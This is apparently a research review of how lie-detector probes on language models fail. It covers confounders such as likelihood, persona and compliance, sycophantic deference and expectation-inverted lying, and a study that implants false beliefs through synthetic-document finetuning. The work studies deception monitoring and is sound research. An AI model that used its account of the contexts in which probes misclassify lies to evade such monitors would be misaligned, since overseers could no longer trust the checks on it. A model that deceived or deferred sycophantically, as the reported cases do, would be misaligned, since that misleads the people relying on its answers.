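| New probe | 0.980 → 0.976 | 0.945 → 0.900 | 0.964 → 0.988 |

Prefilling the model with text it would never have said does not by itself explain the probes' failures. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama by placing both answers under the assistant's prompt instead of the persona's, so that the false answer was the one the model would not have given. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 under the assistant and 0.328 under the persona. The average over all ten probes was 0.798 under the assistant and 0.676 under the persona.

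The "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 shows that a probe can pass several confounder tests and still fail another. It scores 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but 0.171 on the shared-persona prefill. The paper concludes only that there are probably more confounders to find. One candidate is the follow-up question. A flat-earther who says the Earth is round is lying, because he believes it is flat. If the model stays in character when it answers the question, the probe will flag true answers as lies. The persona-belief test might miss this because Nora's prompt describes her opinion without asking the model to voice it.

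Rewording the question might not help. *Did you lie?* compares the original wording with two others, "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" On a benchmark of varied deception, the median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest replies) was 0.82 for the original and 0.79 for each of the others. None of the three wordings specifies whether the answer should follow the character's beliefs or the assistant's.

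The reverse also happens on Gemma 4, where the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe scores 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, but 0.916 on the prefill. Across the nine older probes on Llama, the prefill score's rank correlation with each of the three test scores is between −0.20 and 0.10. Nine probes are too few for a precise estimate, but the tests clearly do not predict which older probes will stay accurate under a persona. Changing the training data gives better evidence that these confounders matter.

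### Training on forced-opposite questions

The new probe builds on the chat version of the probe trained on facts and negations. Von Klinski and colleagues added forced-opposite questions, in which the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt instructs the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. In all three models, the required false answer gets more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability.

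Affirmative statements, negated statements and forced-opposite questions each make up a third of the training data. If true statements comply with the request in the first two groups and violate it in the third, adding the third group lowers the correlation between truth and compliance from 1 to 1/3. In the two-feature model from earlier in the report, with compliance in place of likelihood, a difference-of-means probe would then invert only if the squared length of the compliance component were more than three times that of the truth component. Without the forced-opposite questions, it would invert whenever compliance was stronger than truth. The actual probe used logistic regression, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

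An ablation on Llama separates the effects of the changes. The last row uses only the two original topics, so the improvement doesn't depend on the added chemical-symbols topic.

| Training and reading position | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Shared persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, last token | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| Bare statements, end-of-turn marker | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 | 0.898 |
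| Statements in chat, end-of-turn marker | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| The same with forced-opposite questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |

With chemical symbols included, the new probe also scores 1.000 on all three tests, and 0.976 on the prefill. The forced-opposite questions made no difference on the likelihood test because the probe already had a perfect score. They corrected how the probe responds to compliance and, to a lesser extent, to persona belief. Most of the improvement under the shared persona came from reading activations at the end-of-turn marker instead of at the last word.

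The perfect compliance score is limited evidence of generalisation because the test has the same structure as the new training data. In both, a system prompt gives an explicit rule, the false answer obeys it and the true answer breaks it. The probe hasn't just memorised the test, though, since it has to transfer from yes-or-no questions to sums in brackets.

The shared-persona prefill is further from the training data. Its answers are free-form sentences, and the persona prompts don't specify what the model should say about the facts in question. On Gemma 4, the chat probe without forced-opposite questions scores 0.215 on this prefill, and the new probe scores 0.988. This is the most convincing result in the paper. However, DolusChat, which was trained without forced-opposite questions, also does well on the prefill in all three models, and slightly better than the new probe on Gemma 3.

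The new probe scores lowest on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the British wizard under the shared persona is 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world. The questions may also contribute, since one of them is whether a winged horse is a living animal, which is less straightforwardly factual than the shape of the Earth.

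### What else changes with the context

In the quiz, the false answer is more probable, but it also earns a point and continues a pattern of wrong answers. A probe that scores high can't be relying mainly on any of these properties, but a low score is harder to interpret. Goldowsky-Dill's RepE probe may score 0.399 because it responds to likelihood, to the incentive, or to the suggestion that the game is about giving wrong answers.

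The quiz could separate likelihood from incentive if the answers shown and the answers rewarded varied independently. Half the conversations would show mostly wrong answers and half mostly right ones, and each half would include some conversations that award points for wrong answers and some that award them for right ones. The model might not always assign the higher probability to the kind of answer shown when the other kind earns the points, so the experimenter would have to measure the probabilities and keep the conversations where the more probable answer is not the rewarded one. Von Klinski and colleagues did not run this version.

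The printed factual assessment creates a different problem for the probes that pass. In round 17 the word "Yes" is directly below the question, so the true answer also repeats a word in the prompt. A probe that checked only whether the answer matched the assessment would score 1.000 without using any knowledge about prime numbers. Jayabahu's main experiment has the same weakness, since its prompt includes the secret bit. Removing the assessment from the final question would easily fix this, provided the false answer remained more probable. The persona-belief and compliance tests don't have this problem, since their prompts never mark an answer as correct. Nora's prompt mentions 42, but only as a result she rejects.

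Using facts the model knows also limits what the test can show, because the true answer is always the one that would be probable without the misleading context. A probe could pass by tracking this default probability, which the model may still compute before the context overrides it. For the probes trained on facts, the negated statements in the training data are evidence against this explanation, but only if those statements still form a reversed set on Llama 3.3. Ruling out default probability altogether would require true statements that are improbable even in a neutral context.

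A probe can also score low because the model represents truth differently in an unusual context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions of a statement, with and without a relevant passage in front of it. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two difference vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and most similar in middle layers, but they never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the vector's direction more than passages that agreed with it. A probe fitted in neutral contexts could therefore fail in a misleading one even if it had tracked only truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports each probe's main results at a single layer, between 18 and 36 on Llama, so it is hard to tell how much the failures depend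 on the choice of layer.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put related sentences, unrelated sentences or random characters before a statement and measured the effect on truth probes' scores. Relevant premises changed the scores, as they should, but text with no bearing on the statement often did too. The shared-persona results are partly protected from this because they compare answers within each persona before averaging over the fifteen, so a shift that affects all of a persona's answers equally cancels out. The scores under the original prompts are not protected, because their true and false answers come from different contexts.

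### When a true statement counts as a lie

Ying and colleagues also use a context that calls for false statements, but they reverse the labels. They place true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." True statements then count as lies, because they violate what the user expects, and false statements count as honest. Ying and colleagues call this expectation-inverted lying.

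With these labels, a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this set, and a perfect detector of whether the statement meets the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1. Ying and colleagues report a joint AUROC of about 0.55 for this set and a set of sycophantic answers, using probes trained on ordinary facts. If that figure applies to this set alone, the probes' AUROC for ranking true statements above false ones would be about 0.45. That would mean either that the probes track neither truth nor expectation well in this context, or that the two influences nearly cancel.

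Ying and colleagues don't report the statements' likelihoods, so it isn't certain that the prompt makes the false ones more probable. They used Llama 3.3 70B. When Long and colleagues told a closely related model, Llama-3.1-70B, to deceive, its answers were still correct 60% of the time. The reversal may be just as incomplete in Ying and colleagues' experiment.

In the opposite direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts. Every false statement in its training data is also one the user expects, so the labels don't distinguish falsehood from met expectations. If the probe had learned to detect met expectations, it should have done well on ordinary facts, where the user asks for a fact and so expects a true statement. The low score suggests that it learned factual truth to some extent, with the sign reversed.

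The sycophantic set uses a gentler context, a biography of a supposed expert who favours a particular answer. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with the biography included. They counted it as lying when the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's. In the honest comparison cases, the expert happens to favour the model's original answer. In both cases the model generated the answer and agreed with the expert, so neither likelihood nor agreement should separate them very well. The set is therefore closer to a matched set than a reversed one.

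Probes trained on four kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, scored only 0.62 on the sycophantic set with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.74 with the corresponding base model. But a model that defers to a professor may have come to represent the professor's answer as true, in which case it isn't lying. Consistent with this, Llama deferred less often when its confidence in its original answer was higher. The low score could therefore mean that some of the labels are wrong.

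A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, including the expectation-inverted set. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general truth direction that narrower training data fail to reveal. But a probe for factual truth would score near 0 on the expectation-inverted set, so a probe that scores highly both there and on ordinary facts must be tracking something else, such as whether a statement is honest given what the user expects. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on the opposite labels in the same kind of conflict. If the prompt asks for dishonesty and the model says that Paris is in France, their probe should classify the statement as true, and the jointly trained probe should classify it as a lie. Detecting false information therefore requires a probe like theirs, because the jointly trained probe would give the wrong answer when a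 model has been told to lie.

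## Implausible truths and plausible falsehoods

A misleading prompt makes a false answer probable for the length of one conversation. Some falsehoods need no prompt, because most people would believe them anyway, and some truths sound wrong to anyone who hasn't looked them up. A test set that contains both can show whether a probe follows truth or plausibility, meaning how believable people find a claim. The full design has four cells:

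| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| True | The planet closest to the Sun is Mercury | The hottest planet is Venus |
| False | The hottest planet is Mercury | The planet closest to the Sun is Venus |

The plausibility labels assume a reader who knows the order of the planets but has never read about their temperatures. That reader would expect the planet nearest the Sun to be the hottest, but Venus is hotter because its thick atmosphere traps more heat. Each planet and each property occurs once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so no single word predicts truth. The word "Mercury" does predict plausibility, so a real test would need many such quartets on different topics.

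The designs in the previous sections mostly do not separate plausibility from truth. "The city of Paris is not in Italy" is improbable text, but anyone would believe it. In the quiz that rewards wrong answers, "Yes" is an improbable reply to the question of whether 11 is prime, but people would still find it plausible. A probe that detected only plausibility could therefore pass both tests.

### What each explanation predicts

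Implausible truths and plausible falsehoods help show whether a probe tracks truth or plausibility. A probe that tracks truth should score "The hottest planet is Venus" above "The hottest planet is Mercury", and a probe that tracks plausibility should do the opposite. On a large set of such items, the AUROC for separating true from false statements would be near 1 for the truth probe and near 0 for the plausibility probe.

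A likelihood detector could score either the implausible truth or the plausible falsehood higher, depending on how often writers mention the truth. The heat of Venus is surprising, so astronomy books mention it often, and a model may well give "Venus" a higher probability than "Mercury" after "The hottest planet is". The detector would then score the true statement higher. For a surprising fact that writers rarely mention, it would score the plausible falsehood higher.

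With all four cells, a researcher can also estimate how much each property contributes to a probe's score. Let TP be the average score of the true and plausible statements, FI that of the false and implausible ones, and so on. Then

truth effect = ½ [(TP − FP) + (TI − FI)]

plausibility effect = ½ [(TP − TI) + (FP − FI)]

Suppose that a probe's average scores are 0.9 for plausible truths, 0.6 for implausible truths, 0.5 for plausible falsehoods and 0.1 for implausible falsehoods. It scores implausible truths above plausible falsehoods on average, so a test on those two groups alone would make it look like a truth probe. But plausibility raises its score by 0.35 on average, nearly as much as the 0.45 for truth. A threshold set on ordinary statements would probably misclassify many implausible truths and plausible falsehoods.

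### How to measure plausibility

Human ratings measure plausibility most directly, if the raters don't know the answers. An astronomer would call the Venus sentence believable because they know it is true, so their rating would partly measure truth. Researchers could collect each rating before anyone checks the fact and discard it if the rater already knew the answer.

Ratings from a language model also fail to separate plausibility from truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in language models. To predict which claims a model would accept, they had the unmodified model rate each one on a scale where 1 meant impossible, 5 meant false but conceivable, and 10 meant true. A model that correctly classifies a claim as false should never rate it above 5, however believable the claim is.

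Their other measure was the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in a two-option question. It predicted acceptance much better than the ratings did, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures of success. But because this is the probability of choosing an answer, it may reflect the model's beliefs about the world more than how often people write the claim. The log-probability of the bare statement could rank the claims differently.

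The safest procedure is to assign statements to cells by human ratings and report the log-probabilities in each cell. If the implausible truths are also less probable than the plausible falsehoods, neither plausibility nor likelihood can explain a probe's high score. If they are more probable, a high score rules out only plausibility. Experimenters should also check that the model has learned the implausible truths, because a truth probe would also score lower on facts the model hasn't learned. This check makes the set harder to build, because a model that has learned a fact usually assigns the true answer a high probability.

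### TruthfulQA as a source of probable falsehoods

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, seems to be a good source of plausible falsehoods. Its questions concern misconceptions and superstitions, so many people have written the false answers, and a model trained on that text may assign them high probability.

TruthfulQA changes too many things at once to serve as a controlled test. For a probe trained on statements about cities, the topics and the question-and-answer format are new and the falsehoods are more tempting, and any of these differences could lower its score. Comparing the true and false answers to the same question keeps the topic constant within the pair, but the pair still differs from the training data. The true answer to a question about a superstition is also often a denial, so polarity can vary with truth. It is therefore unclear why Vicidomini's single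 axis scored lower when TruthfulQA pairs were added to the CounterFact pairs.

A fairer comparison would add questions on the same topics, in the same style, for which the popular belief is correct. If a probe failed only where the popular belief was wrong, topic and format could not explain the failure. The researcher would still need to measure the answers' log-probabilities, since a newer model may not assign high probability to a false answer that an older model did.

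### Crossing validity with plausibility

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, carried out a full crossing with logical validity in the place of truth. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Psychologists have known for decades that people tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion. These are examples from the study:

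| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The dataset combines each of the 64 possible types of premise pair with ten sets of related words, once with a plausible conclusion and once with an implausible one, which gives 1,280 arguments. Ten instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, classified each argument as valid or invalid.

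When Qwen2.5-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, plausibility had a large effect. The model classified all the valid arguments with plausible conclusions as valid, but only 61% of those with implausible conclusions. Among the invalid arguments, it classified 32.5% of those with plausible conclusions as valid and 2% of those with implausible ones. By the formulas above, validity raised the rate of "valid" answers by 63 percentage points and plausibility raised it by 35. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the second figure the content effect. It fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned step by step.

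They then compared two difference-of-means directions, both computed from activations just before the answer. The validity direction runs from "invalid" answers to "valid" ones. For the plausibility direction, they asked the models whether each of 1,056 conclusions, given without premises, was true, and took the direction from "false" answers to "true" ones. In both cases, they grouped activations by the model's own answer, whether or not it was correct. They compared the directions only at layers where each could reverse more than 75% of the answers in its own task, and these were late layers.

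In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.53 to 0.64, or an angle of 50 to 58 degrees. (One passage of the paper gives the lower limit as 0.48.) By comparison, directions fitted for whether a request is harmless and whether one term is broader than another had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction.

Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction also reversed the models' judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction reversed their judgements of plausibility. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this reversed more than 75% of answers. In Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

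This is good evidence that the directions overlap just before an answer, but the answer words may cause part of the overlap. The model is about to write "valid" or "invalid" in one task and "true" or "false" in the other, and "valid" and "true" have similar meanings. The control tasks have no such near-synonyms, so they do not rule this out. Random letter codes like those in Jayabahu's game would be a better control.

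Using the models' own answers as labels also confounds validity with plausibility. The reported accuracies imply that 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. A validity direction computed from the averages of such groups will partly reflect plausibility, even if the model represents the two properties separately. This could also help to explain why, across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect was about 5.6 percentage points larger for each 0.1 increase in the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions. A model with a larger content effect produces more confounded labels, which should raise the cosine.

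But confounded labels can't explain all of the overlap. With step-by-step reasoning, the content effect was small, so the labels were much less confounded, yet the cosines were not significantly different. This also shows that overlap isn't enough to produce biased answers.

Bertolazzi and colleagues call a conclusion "plausible" if it is factually true, so their plausibility direction is what other papers would call a truth direction. Their study has no implausible truths or plausible falsehoods, so it cannot show whether truth probes detect plausibility. However, it suggests that a direction fitted on truth labels can also carry information about whether a claim follows from its premises. A truth probe might then score a false conclusion higher after premises that support it. Testing this would require reading the activations at the end of the conclusion, rather than just before the model's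 answer as Bertolazzi and colleagues did.

### Making a model accept a falsehood

Slocum and colleagues produced plausible falsehoods of a different kind, by trying to make a model accept claims that it had no reason to accept before. They wrote 24 false claims in four categories, ranging from recent events to violations of basic physics. For each claim they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then tried to implant the claim in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods:

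- Prompting: they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one.
- Model editing: they changed selected weights directly, using a method called AlphaEdit.
- Synthetic document finetuning: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues' standard probe was a logistic regression on layer 35. They fitted it to 200 true and false answers to questions about what category a thing belongs to, such as company or plant. They tested it on two-option questions about the implanted claims and counted a success when the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false.

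The adversarial probe was a harder test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents for 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts for which they had not trained it. They fitted a linear probe at layer 15 to separate true from false statements in 59 of the 60 domains, then tested it on the one left out. The probe's training labels thus marked the other implanted claims as false, and the question was whether what it learned would expose the remaining one. These were the results for claims implanted with synthetic documents:

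| Category | Example of a false claim | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Assad's regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Mostly classified as true | Missed the falsehood in every domain |
| Earlier events, conceivable but false | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly classified as true | Missed it in three of five domains |
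| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly classified as true | Detected it |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often classified as true | Detected it |

Prompting had similar results on the standard probe, but the adversarial probe detected most of the prompted claims. Model editing performed poorly in most of the paper's tests.

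The results for the latest events are weak evidence about truth detection because the model's training data end before those events, so its activations can't contain the facts. Slocum and colleagues also chose real events that were surprising, such as the fall of Assad's regime, so the false versions often seemed more plausible to the model even before any further training. A probe can do no better than follow plausibility on such claims.

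For the other categories, the standard probe might be tracking either likelihood or a changed belief. Training a model on thousands of documents that assert a claim makes the claim more probable and may also lead the model to represent it as true, in which case likelihood and belief agree again. The question format adds another ambiguity, because the correct option in the probe's training questions is presumably also the one the model would usually choose. A probe that detected only "the answer this model would give" would therefore classify an implanted answer as true once the documents had changed the model's choice.

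The models' behaviour suggests that training changed their beliefs, at least for the more plausible claims. After training on documents that recommended baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model could apply the higher temperature in tasks that never mentioned the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models trained on documents also tended to defend their claims through four rounds of debate, whereas models given the claims in a prompt often gave them up. The standard probe classified the claims as true in both cases, so its output does not indicate how firmly a model holds a claim.

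Slocum and colleagues also probed the models after telling them that their training had included something false and that they should rely on common sense. The share of claims that the probe classified as true fell more for prompting than for document training. This matches how the models behaved, but the instruction would presumably also make the false answer less probable, so the result doesn't rule out likelihood as the explanation.

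Other results suggest that the models learned what the documents said without weighing whether it was credible. Replacing the fictional experts and institutions in the documents with well-known real ones, or removing them altogether, made little difference. Slocum and colleagues also headed every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the models' belief only in the egregious claims.

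One of their side experiments could help separate the two explanations. They trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that labeled the claims as false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model did not assert the claims, so its answers gave no sign that it believed them. Repeated exposure may still have made the claims more probable. If the log-probability of the claims on their own did rise, a likelihood probe should classify them as true in this model, while a belief probe should classify them as false.

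If a model has been made to believe a false claim such as "cakes bake at 450°F", a probe that classifies the claim as true is wrong about cakes but may be right about what the model represents. No probe can recover a fact that the model no longer represents, so low accuracy on fully implanted claims isn't evidence that likelihood confounds the probe.

The adversarial results are hard to interpret because the probe caught implausible falsehoods and missed plausible ones, as a plausibility detector would. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction into simpler features and found that one responds to normal or typical text. They also found that their synthetic documents contain far more words for surprise than ordinary web text. They suspect the probe uses this difference, and warn that being able to tell implanted claims apart does not show that the model disbelieves them.

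The implanted true facts are a partial control, since the probe had to classify them as true even though they also came from synthetic documents. A full control would include surprising truths. If the probe classified those as false too, it would be detecting implausibility. The paper's four categories sort only the false claims by plausibility, so the results don't include this test.

### Unlikely wording and unlikely content

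A true statement can also be improbable because of how it is written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made the statements in four datasets less like ordinary text while keeping the facts the same. They added one to five typing errors per statement, inserted stray punctuation at intervals of 25 down to 5 characters, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth value.

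They measured how unusual each reworded dataset was by its average perplexity, which is the length-normalised log-probability in another form:

perplexity = exp(−log P(w₁ … wₙ) / n)

A sentence whose tokens have an average log-probability of −2 has a perplexity of 7.4, and one with an average of −3 has a perplexity of 20. Haller and colleagues checked perplexity on a model with public training data and found that datasets with higher perplexity contained fewer word sequences from the training data (a correlation of −0.69).

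For every reworded dataset, they trained new probes and tested them on held-out statements with the same kind of rewording. This tests whether any probe can separate true from false in the reworded text, and not whether an existing probe still works. On the simplest dataset, short statements about topics such as cities and animals, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of AUROC against perplexity for a small neural-network probe, with more negative values for a steeper fall:

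| Model | Simple statements | TruthfulQA | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.29 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but some are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with a single predictor. They must be scaled some other way, so they show which models and datasets deteriorate faster but not how many points of AUROC are lost. Gemma's flat slopes may not mean that its representations are robust, because a probe that performs poorly from the start can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues excluded a one-billion-parameter Llama model from their comparison of sizes for this reason.

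Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the decline. On exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original wording, the slope was about as steep as on the full set (−0.67 and −0.53).

Perplexity doesn't explain every result. Translation lowered the AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation changed neither, and Haller and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representations are robust to negation and that earlier failures came from the trained probes. But they refitted their probes on negated statements. As the Paris examples showed, a probe trained only on negated statements can learn whether a city and country belong together and reverse the answer. The unchanged AUROC could therefore come from a probe that relies on association alone.

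The paper concludes that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. This differs from claiming that truth probes detect likelihood. The rewording affects true and false statements alike, so high perplexity doesn't predict either label. A likelihood detector could still separate true from false statements by whatever gap in probability remained between the right country and the wrong one. Typing errors might shrink that gap, or might make it harder for the model to recognise which country a sentence names, and one would expect AUROC to fall in either case.

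Hu and colleagues distinguish a sentence's message from its wording. "The city of Paris is in Frnace" has a common message but a rare spelling. "The hottest planet is Mercury" is false but has ordinary wording, and its probability depends mainly on how often people make that claim. Misspelling a sentence makes it less probable but no less plausible, so a probe that stays accurate despite typing errors may still misclassify a plausible falsehood written in correct English.

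The reworded statements would be more useful for testing likelihood if researchers mixed them with the originals. A misspelt truth such as "The city of Paris is in Frnace" may well be less probable than a correctly spelt falsehood such as "The city of Paris is in Italy". Researchers could build a reversed set from such pairs, using the model's own log-probabilities to confirm that the truth in each pair is less probable than the falsehood, but the true statements would still be easy to believe. Adding correctly spelt truths and misspelt falsehoods to the training data would keep a probe from treating spelling as a sign of truth.

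## Matching on log-probability and regressing it out

Statistical controls need only an existing set of statements and their log-probabilities, whereas negated statements, misleading quizzes and misspelt truths all require new test items. The researcher can keep only the true and false statements that are about equally probable, or keep all of them and adjust for log-probability by regression. Both methods work reasonably well when truth and log-probability are moderately correlated, but badly when they are almost perfectly correlated, as they are in some of the standard truth datasets.

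### Matching true and false statements

A likelihood-matched set takes five steps to build and use:

1. Choose a measure of likelihood, such as the log-probability of the final word given the rest, and compute it for every statement with the model under study.
2. Set a caliper, which is the largest difference that still counts as a match. A caliper of 0.2 allows one statement to be at most 1.22 times as probable as the other.
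3. For each true statement, find the unused false statement with the closest log-probability. Keep the pair if it falls within the caliper and drop the true statement if it doesn't.
4. Check that log-probability alone has an AUROC near 0.5 on the surviving statements, and that the other measures of likelihood do too.
5. Score the probe on the surviving statements.

The third step can discard nearly all the statements. If log-probabilities are normally distributed with equal variance among the true and the false statements, and truth and log-probability have correlation r, the two distributions overlap by 2Φ(−r/√(1 − r²)). At 0.85, the correlation for Marks and Tegmark's city statements, the overlap is 11%, so 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements would give roughly 110 close pairs. At 0.95, the correlation for their Spanish translations, the same number of statements would give about two.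 A wider caliper keeps more pairs, but the true statement then tends to be the more probable one in each pair, which is the problem matching was meant to solve.

Matching on the final word also leaves only truths whose correct ending the model gave a low probability, and many of these will be facts it hasn't learned. A low score on a matched set could therefore mean either that the probe relies on likelihood or that the model lacks the facts. A high score is still good evidence for the probe, since the measured likelihood can't explain it.

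A researcher could test the model's knowledge separately and keep only the facts it gets right, but few would pass both filters, as with implausible truths. Such facts are easier to find when matching on total log-probability. In the invented figures from the start of the report, the true sentence about Ouagadougou and the false one about Paris have similar totals, and a model could easily know both facts. But their final words differ in log-probability (−0.3 and −4.0), so a probe that detected only surprising endings would still separate them.

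Misleading contexts offer a better way to match answers on probability, because they don't require dropping the easy facts. An experimenter could vary the number of wrong answers shown in a quiz until "Yes" and "No" were about equally probable.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation keeps every statement. It measures how strongly a probe's score s goes with truth t among statements of equal log-probability l, assuming that the relationships are linear. The researcher fits one regression that predicts the score from log-probability and another that predicts truth from log-probability, then correlates what the two regressions leave unexplained. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure to remove the effects of layer and dataset from measures of how well activations separate. With a single control variable, the result can be computed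 directly from the three ordinary correlations:

r(s,t | l) = [r(s,t) − r(s,l)·r(t,l)] / √[(1 − r(s,l)²)(1 − r(t,l)²)]

Take an invented probe whose score correlates at 0.90 with truth and also at 0.90 with log-probability. The result depends heavily on how closely truth and log-probability are related in the dataset:

| Correlation between truth and log-probability | Partial correlation of score with truth | Variance inflation of the truth coefficient |
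|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 10.3 |

The last column is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the figure in the first column. When a regression predicts the probe's score from both truth and log-probability, the correlation between these two predictors multiplies the variance of the estimated truth coefficient by this factor. At r = 0.95, a thousand statements give about as precise an estimate of that coefficient as 97 would if truth and log-probability were uncorrelated.

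The score correlates equally with truth and log-probability, so its partial correlation with each, controlling for the other, is the same 0.33. These data are therefore no better evidence that the probe detects truth than that it detects likelihood.

The partial correlation is also sensitive to small changes in the score's correlation with log-probability. If that correlation is 0.86 instead of 0.90, and truth and log-probability still correlate at 0.95, the partial correlation with truth rises to 0.52. If the score's correlation with log-probability is 0.94, the partial correlation falls to 0.07. Switching from total to length-normalised log-probability could easily cause a shift of that size. More statements of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not this dependence on the measure, so data in which truth and likelihood nearly coincide can't show which one a probe detects.

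Some researchers remove log-probability from the probe's score but not from the truth labels, then compute an AUROC. This leaves the numerator of the formula unchanged but makes the result look much weaker. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the adjusted score would correlate with truth at only 0.10, an AUROC of about 0.56. A low AUROC after this adjustment therefore doesn't prove that the probe detected only likelihood.

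### Adding log-probability as a feature

Another approach is to ask whether activations help to predict truth once log-probability is available. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a general method for questions of this kind. Let B be the baseline information and φ(X) the activations. They train one probe on both together and one on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations, and take the difference in performance:

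Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

The more common comparison trains one probe on the activations alone and another on the baseline alone, then subtracts the second probe's performance from the first's. This can hide information that the activations add to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. Because most words are unambiguous, this representation would do worse than a simple list of words, and subtraction would give a negative result. Conditional probing would instead measure what the representation adds to the word list.

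The choice of method affected the results on real models. In RoBERTa, an older language model with twelve layers, subtraction suggested that information about part of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word alone fades, while the information that depends on context persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods gave consistent results.

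For a truth probe, B would contain the total, length-normalised and final-word log-probabilities, along with the number of tokens. These few numbers can be lost if they are compressed together with many activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) first compressed a handful of surface features together with 24,576 activation values. The surface features kept only 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe behaved as if it had never received them. Kirin's solution was to compress the activations alone and add the surface features afterwards.

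When log-probability already predicts truth almost perfectly, activations can improve the prediction only slightly. On the city statements, a pure likelihood detector would have an AUROC of about 0.99, so activations could add at most 0.01. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which deals with continuous targets, divides the gain by the headroom, the gap between what the baseline explains and what the full input could explain. This makes gains comparable across datasets, but a gain of 0.005 on the city statements would still depend on a few unusual statements, even if it counted as half the headroom.

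### Erasing likelihood from the activations

The methods so far adjust a probe's score or add to its input. Erasure changes the activations themselves, so that no linear function of them correlates with log-probability, and the researcher then trains a new truth probe on what remains. A standard tool for this is *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", which alters the activations as little as possible. It learns a fixed linear map that can be applied to new statements without knowing their log-probabilities. If the log-probability z of every statement is available, a more precise version subtracts from each activation x whatever z predicts:

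x′ = x − [Cov(x, z) / Var(z)]·(z − mean of z)

This is the residual of a regression again, computed for every coordinate of the activation, plus a constant that keeps the average unchanged.

Erasure can go badly wrong if the researcher fits it on statements where truth and likelihood are correlated. In the two-feature model used earlier, a linear score is a mixture of truth t and likelihood l. To be uncorrelated with l, the score has to be proportional to t − r·l, where r is the correlation between truth and likelihood in the data used to fit the erasure. Leaving out the noise, this gives the following scores:

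| Statement | Erasure fitted where r = 0.95 | Erasure fitted where r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True and likely | +0.05 | +1 |
| True but unlikely | +1.95 | +1 |
| False but likely | −1.95 | −1 |
| False and unlikely | −0.05 | −1 |

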